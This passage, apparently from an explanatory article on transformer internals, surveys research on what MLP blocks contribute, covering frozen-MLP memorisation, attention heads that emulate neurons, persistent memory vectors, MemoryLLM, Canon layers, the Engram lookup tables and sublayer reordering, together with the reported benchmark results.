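Frozen-MLP was almost perfect at both lookup tasks but much worse at memorising. Of the 262,144 random pairs the models had to learn, the standard model learned all, Frozen-QK 69 percent and Frozen-MLP 19 percent. Freezing the MLPs removed half of the trainable parameters, but the model also stored less in each remaining one, 1.13 bits compared with 2.98 in the standard model. Attention also contributed to memorising, since freezing the query and key matrices removed only 8 percent of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points.

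More training can make up for missing MLPs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites earlier experiments in which models learned facts from invented biographies. Transformers without MLPs could store these facts about as efficiently as other designs if each biography appeared 1,000 times in training, but the differences between designs were larger at 100 appearances. As in the trigger task, the MLP's advantage in storing associations comes at least partly from learning them faster.

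### Doing the MLP's work with attention

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that an attention head can reproduce an MLP neuron exactly. Take an ungated neuron with pre-activation z and activation Swish(z). The construction adds one extra token to the text and lets the head attend only to that token and to its own position:

1. The query and key matrices make the score of the head's own position higher than that of the extra token by z.
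2. Softmax gives the head's own position a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. The value is z at the head's own position and 0 at the extra token, so the weighted sum is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is Swish(z).
4. The output matrix multiplies this number by the neuron's write vector.

If z is 2, the weight is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Rescaled versions closely approximate GELU and ReLU neurons. The construction does not contradict the proof that attention alone leads to rank collapse, because it keeps the residual connections, which preserve the extra token from layer to layer.

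Replacing MLP neurons with attention heads takes one head per neuron, so a layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, would need another 49,152. Huben and Morris expect such a model to be slower and did not train one. The extra heads take no information from other words, so they are MLP neurons in a different form. Softmax supplies the nonlinearity, as it does in the idealised model of factual recall without an MLP.

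Four years earlier, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) described a replacement that needs less compute. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, they removed the MLPs and gave every attention head extra keys and values. These "persistent vectors" are learned in training and are the same for every text, like the read and write vectors of an MLP. Each head applies one softmax to the words and the persistent vectors together, so giving more weight to stored information leaves less for the context.

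Replacing the MLPs with persistent vectors barely affected performance at the scale tested. A model with 39 million parameters needed 1.01 bits per character to predict Wikipedia text, compared with 1.02 for a transformer of the same size. A version with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million on this dataset and was slightly worse on another, at 1.08 bits against 1.07. Without the persistent vectors, the model was equivalent to a transformer with no MLPs and performed poorly, so it still needed somewhere to store information, though not necessarily in a separate block.

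Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried letting half of the heads attend only to the text and the other half only to the persistent vectors. This worked less well than letting every head use both. The divided model had fewer usable parameters, which may explain part of the difference. However, a model with the same number of parameters as the combined version, but a separate softmax for each source, also did worse. These results come from small models, so it is unclear whether the design would match a modern transformer at a much larger scale.

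### MLPs that never receive the context

In a parallel model such as Pythia, the first layer's MLP receives no context. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, extend this to every layer. Attention reads the residual stream as usual, but each MLP reads only the token's original embedding:

h″ = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(e))

Here e is the embedding. The MLP at "bank" then adds the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about money. Since the vocabulary is finite, the outputs can be computed once and kept in a table outside the processor's main memory. Jaiswal and colleagues call the remaining parameters "active". They trained these models on 50 billion tokens of web text:

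| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 |
| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 |

MemoryLLM, whose MLPs receive no context, had 12 percent higher perplexity than a standard model of the same total size. But it did better than a standard model with a similar number of active parameters, so MLPs remain useful even when they only store information about single tokens.

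Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by moving three eighths of each MLP's parameters into a module that reads the residual stream. In models with about a billion parameters, this design nearly matched the standard one. Much of an MLP's capacity can therefore work without context, as long as some of it has access to context.

Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the MLP outputs in a trained MemoryLLM to see which tasks lost the most accuracy. Halving the outputs reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 51.6 to 31.7 percent. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell only from 70.2 to 68.0 percent. They conclude that recall depends on the MLPs more than reasoning does.

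Some of their other evidence is weaker. The model scored 52.3 percent on the reasoning test Winogrande before any change, and guessing gives 50 percent, so there was little accuracy to lose. They also classify LAMBADA as a recall task, although the task is to predict the last word of a passage, usually from clues in the passage itself.

Unlike MemoryLLM's, an ordinary MLP can change how much each earlier word counts in the merged vector. Suppose the vector contains one unit from each of two earlier words. If a neuron detects the first word's contribution and adds another unit in the same direction, that word's share rises from a half to two thirds, even though the MLP has read no other position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, who had earlier measured contributions by vector length, found in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2024) that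 MLPs emphasise particular kinds of word combinations in both BERT-style and decoder-only models. The residual connection and normalisation around the MLP tended to cancel part of the change. An attention map alone therefore does not show how strongly each word is represented after a full layer.

### Adding a separate route for neighbouring tokens

In standard transformers, only attention moves information between positions, even from one token to the next. Two recent designs add a simpler way to do this.

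Allen-Zhu's *Canon layers* add a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

h′_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_(t−1) + w_2 ⊙ h_(t−2) + w_3 ⊙ h_(t−3)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of a vector is multiplied by its own weight, which is learned but does not depend on the text. Canon layers can go before or inside either block. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, they add less than 0.5 percent to the parameter count. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, an unoptimised version increased running time by 12 to 21 percent.

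A Canon layer can do the job of a previous-token head, so the model needs only one attention layer for a lookup that otherwise takes two. In a copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors with at least 128 entries. With either a second layer or Canon layers, 16 entries were enough. Models with no position encoding failed almost completely at Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, but adding Canon layers often brought them level with models that use rotary encoding. Canon layers can therefore handle much of the task of locating nearby tokens.

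The largest gains came on chains of lookups, where models with Canon layers completed two to four times as many steps. Saving one attention layer cannot explain this, because Canon layers in the first block alone produced only a small part of the gain. In some cases, the full set also made no difference to single lookups but greatly improved longer chains.

Allen-Zhu attributes the improvement to faster learning. A model learns short chains first and has to revise the features it stores in lower layers and at earlier positions to learn longer ones. Canon layers give the training signal a direct path to those layers and positions. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy with much more training.

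DeepSeek's *Engram*, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe, looks up short sequences of tokens in a table. They illustrate the work it is meant to save with an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In a standard model, the vector at "Wales" first represented the country, then the title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana only in layer 6. Engram tries to provide the result in one step:

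1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position.
2. A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors, and Engram retrieves those rows.
3. A gate compares the retrieved information with the residual stream and reduces it towards zero if the two do not fit.
4. Engram adds the result to the stream before the layer's attention block.

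Cheng and colleagues compared two 30-layer models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and using 3.8 billion of them per token. One model used Engram in layers 2 and 15 and had fewer MLP experts to make room for Engram's tables. It scored 60.4 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 57.4 for the other model, and 55.9 on the reasoning test BBH, compared with 50.9.

The lookup seems to reduce the work the early layers have to do. At the last token of names, the vectors in Engram's layer 5 were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the ordinary model. Such a lookup should help most with names, so Engram may not be seven layers ahead on other tokens. Engram also raised the score on a test of finding several items in a long text from 84.2 to 97.0 percent. Cheng and colleagues think this is because attention no longer has to use capacity on neighbouring tokens.

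Engram still depends on both standard blocks. In a smaller model with a single Engram module, the module worked better at layer 2 than at layer 1, probably because the gate could then use context from one round of attention. Moving about 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token from the experts to the tables gave the best results. Moving more made the model worse, so the tables cannot replace the computation that MLPs perform.

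Cheng and colleagues also switched Engram off in the finished model. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 50.7 to about 15, or 29 percent of the original. It kept 93 percent of its score on C3, a reading test that supplies the relevant text. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of facts. That is true of this model, but the model trained without Engram scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, so the ordinary blocks can store most of this knowledge when the model has no Engram table.

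### Changing the order of the blocks

Attention and MLP blocks also do not have to alternate. Press, Smith and Levy (2020), in *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, trained language models with the blocks in random order. Some did better than models with the standard arrangement, and these tended to have more attention near the bottom and more MLPs near the top.

The "sandwich transformer", which was based on this pattern, starts with several attention blocks in a row, alternates attention and MLP blocks in the middle, and ends with several MLPs. It improved predictions on several word-level and character-level benchmarks without using more parameters, memory or training time. This fits the later finding that models can often do without attention in their upper layers. But the new order did not bring the same improvement in machine translation, so the best arrangement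 depends on the task.
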